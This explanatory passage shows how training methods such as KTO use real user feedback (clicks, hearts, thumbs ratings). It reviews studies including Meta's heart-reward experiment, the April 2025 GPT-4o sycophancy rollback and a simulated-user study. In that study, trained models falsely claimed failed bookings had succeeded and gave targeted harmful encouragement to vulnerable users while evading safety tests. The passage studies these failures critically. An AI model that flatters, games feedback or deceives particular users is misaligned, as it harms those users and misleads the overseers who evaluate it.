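In most of the experiments so far, KTO's good and bad labels came from splitting choices between two answers. A chatbot in everyday use produces such labels directly. Its users normally see one reply to each message and click thumbs-up, thumbs-down or neither.

Real users' ratings are the kind of cheap, plentiful data for which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO. They also come from people who wanted the answer for their own purposes, rather than from annotators following a developer's guidelines.

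### Learning from clicks

In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used KTO on live data from Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones with more than 150 million monthly users. After a reply, Xiaobu suggests several things the user might ask next. Luo and colleagues labelled a set of suggestions good if the user clicked any of them and bad otherwise. They chose KTO because collecting paired judgements for the same conversation is impractical in a live product.

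These labels are noisy. Someone who clicks one suggestion also gives a good label to the ones they ignored, and someone who hardly ever clicks gives bad labels to excellent suggestions. To correct for the second problem, Luo and colleagues weighted each example according to the user's usual click rate $c$:

$$w_{\text{clicked}} = 1 - \alpha\tanh\left(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\right), \qquad w_{\text{ignored}} = 1 + \alpha\tanh\left(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\right)$$

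The midpoint $\mu$ is 7%, which only a quarter of users exceed. The constant $s$ reflects how much click rates vary, and $\alpha$ limits the adjustment. Clicks count for more when they come from people who rarely click. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a click from someone whose rate is $s$ above the midpoint gets a weight of 0.62, and a set that this person ignores gets 1.38. The two weights are reversed for someone whose rate is $s$ below the midpoint.

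Luo and colleagues also gave extra weight to clicks on suggestions that operate the phone, such as one to free up storage. In A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, their system got more clicks than existing alignment methods. This shows that KTO can work on live data, but the system had other new parts, and a short suggestion is much simpler than an open-ended answer.

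### Who rates an answer, and when

Few people rate a chatbot's replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot give a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. If KTO counted every other message as bad, the usual rule for balancing labels would require weighting good answers about 1,000 to 1,500 times as heavily as bad ones. But a user who doesn't react to a message hasn't necessarily disliked it, so most of those bad labels would probably be wrong.

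Reactions come from a non-random sample of users and messages. Hearts are most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when the model is right to refuse.

Users may also rate an answer before they know whether it helped. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. An automated classifier flagged conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs or hand moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

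Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions in ways that went against their own values. These conversations often contained signs of regret. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the mistake.

The high ratings don't prove that users preferred the risky replies to safer ones, because users never saw the alternatives. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, not just the risky reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, each severe form of the problem appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

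### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

To test the effect of training a model on these reactions, Han and colleagues first trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used a million messages, 10% of which had one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one.

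The helpfulness reward was a Bradley-Terry model fitted to annotators' choices between two answers. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding live ratings to a preference-based system, not of replacing preferences with ratings. Three versions of the model each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
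|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain has strong statistical support, but it is only about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. For the smaller gain, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 19%.

The answers became more cheerful but not longer, and cheerfulness rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to end conversations too early, sometimes saying goodbye after every message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often react as they leave. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

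Hearts have some connection with longer-term use. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and people who come back to a chatbot haven't necessarily benefited from it. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so a rise in hearts is weak evidence that the answers improved.

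Another Meta team relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so its main reward came from trained annotators' choices between replies. It used predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would keep chatting only to help select training examples.

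Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. Each test compared models that had been through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so the effect of DPO alone is unknown. The annotators also ranked replies by how engaging they were, so choices between answers can serve the same commercial goal as live ratings.

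### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks user feedback probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

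Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because users had responded well. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up can do well on them without giving better answers.

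We can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI didn't publish a test of each change by itself. The case also isn't evidence against KTO in particular, since OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with several rewards and doesn't mention KTO.

The case doesn't show that training on users' choices between replies would have been safer, either. OpenAI's A/B tests can include side-by-side comparisons, but the company didn't report those results separately. If users had preferred the flattering replies in those comparisons too, training on their choices would probably have caused the same problem.

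### Experiments with simulated users

A controlled experiment had already produced more extreme behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with KTO on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held new conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The training used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

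Simulated users talked with the model in four settings: emotional support, booking tickets, advice on risky decisions and political questions. At first the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful habits, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme political views, because the users rewarded these replies.

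In the emotional-support setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from their background information and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with the rest. In another version, half the users were vulnerable and both groups started their conversations identically, so the model could distinguish them only by what they said later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

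Standard tests of flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change, partly because the model behaved badly only with particular users. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only a little but improved scores on those tests.

Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

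These results show what training can do with such feedback, but they don't measure how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward the harmful replies, and acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic, such as a booking system that always fails. They got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

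### Whether choices would avoid the problem

Williams and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the feedback rather than to KTO. They had first tried a form of Expert Iteration, which trains the model to imitate the best-rated conversations and uses neither KTO's value curve nor bad examples. The results were similar, although training was slower and less reliable.

Preference pairs made from the same users' ratings would push the model in the same direction, because the reply a user rated higher would become the preferred one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if people systematically choose replies that match their views, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training the language model on that reward then makes it agree with users more.

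Asking users to choose between replies would correct some errors, though. A goodbye gets heart reactions partly because users react when they are about to leave. If users instead compared two replies at the same point in a conversation, a needless goodbye would probably lose. A separate baseline for each prompt, like the one in Direct Reward Optimisation, might correct the same error in single ratings. Neither method would help with users who sincerely prefer flattery.

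*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared KTO and DPO on the same preference pairs for OLMo 3 7B. The researchers asked each model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways, such as asking whether it was sure. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer.

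| Training of OLMo 3 7B | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Initial SFT only | 12.5% |
| Further SFT on the preferred answers | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| KTO | 33.6% |

The two-point gap between KTO and DPO is weak evidence that KTO is worse, because the calculation left out the 14% of KTO's replies and 6% of DPO's that had no clear answer.

The source of the answers had a far larger effect. In about half the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and the large model gave in to challenges much more often. DPO on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in more than a third of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

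The pairs themselves didn't appear to favour agreement, since preferred and rejected answers each endorsed the user's view in roughly 6% of cases. Language models wrote all these answers and no users rated them, so the experiment can't tell us whether users reward agreement. But it shows that switching from KTO to DPO, or to pairs, doesn't by itself prevent a model from becoming too agreeable.

Who supplies the judgements may matter more than what form they take. Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts and used the preference model to select among them. Selection barely changed the share of answers that encouraged unhealthy dependence, whereas users had tended to give such conversations a thumbs-up more often. But the two tests used different prompts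 and sources of feedback, so the better result can't be attributed to using choices between answers rather than ratings.

### What published systems use

Developers of recent open models often use DPO, but not always to teach the models what people prefer. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this stage of training mainly as improving the model's abilities beyond what SFT achieves. Its developers deliberately paired good answers with much worse ones. Two language models can produce such pairs cheaply, without any human judgements.

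Companies with many users have other options, as the systems in this section illustrate.

| System | Feedback | Training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Pairs of answers written by language models | SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| OPPO's suggestions | Users' clicks | Weighted KTO |
| Meta's chatbot experiment | Hearts and annotators' judgements | Reinforcement learning with three rewards |
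| Meta's characters | Mainly annotators' choices | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4o's April 2025 update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other signals | Reinforcement learning with several rewards |

Users can also give more detailed feedback than a click. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method that learns from users' follow-up messages in real conversations, such as corrections, and from their earlier chats. It improved on strong baselines in how well it served individual users, but it trained on a fixed set of conversations rather than on a live product.

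The popularity of an objective is poor evidence of its quality, because cost and available data limit the choice. A developer who can generate pairs with two models has little need for KTO, while one with millions of clicks and no pairs can't use DPO directly. Direct comparisons are more informative. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares DPO with PPO on the same prompts and uses DPO for the final models, but we can't tell from that comparison how KTO would have done.
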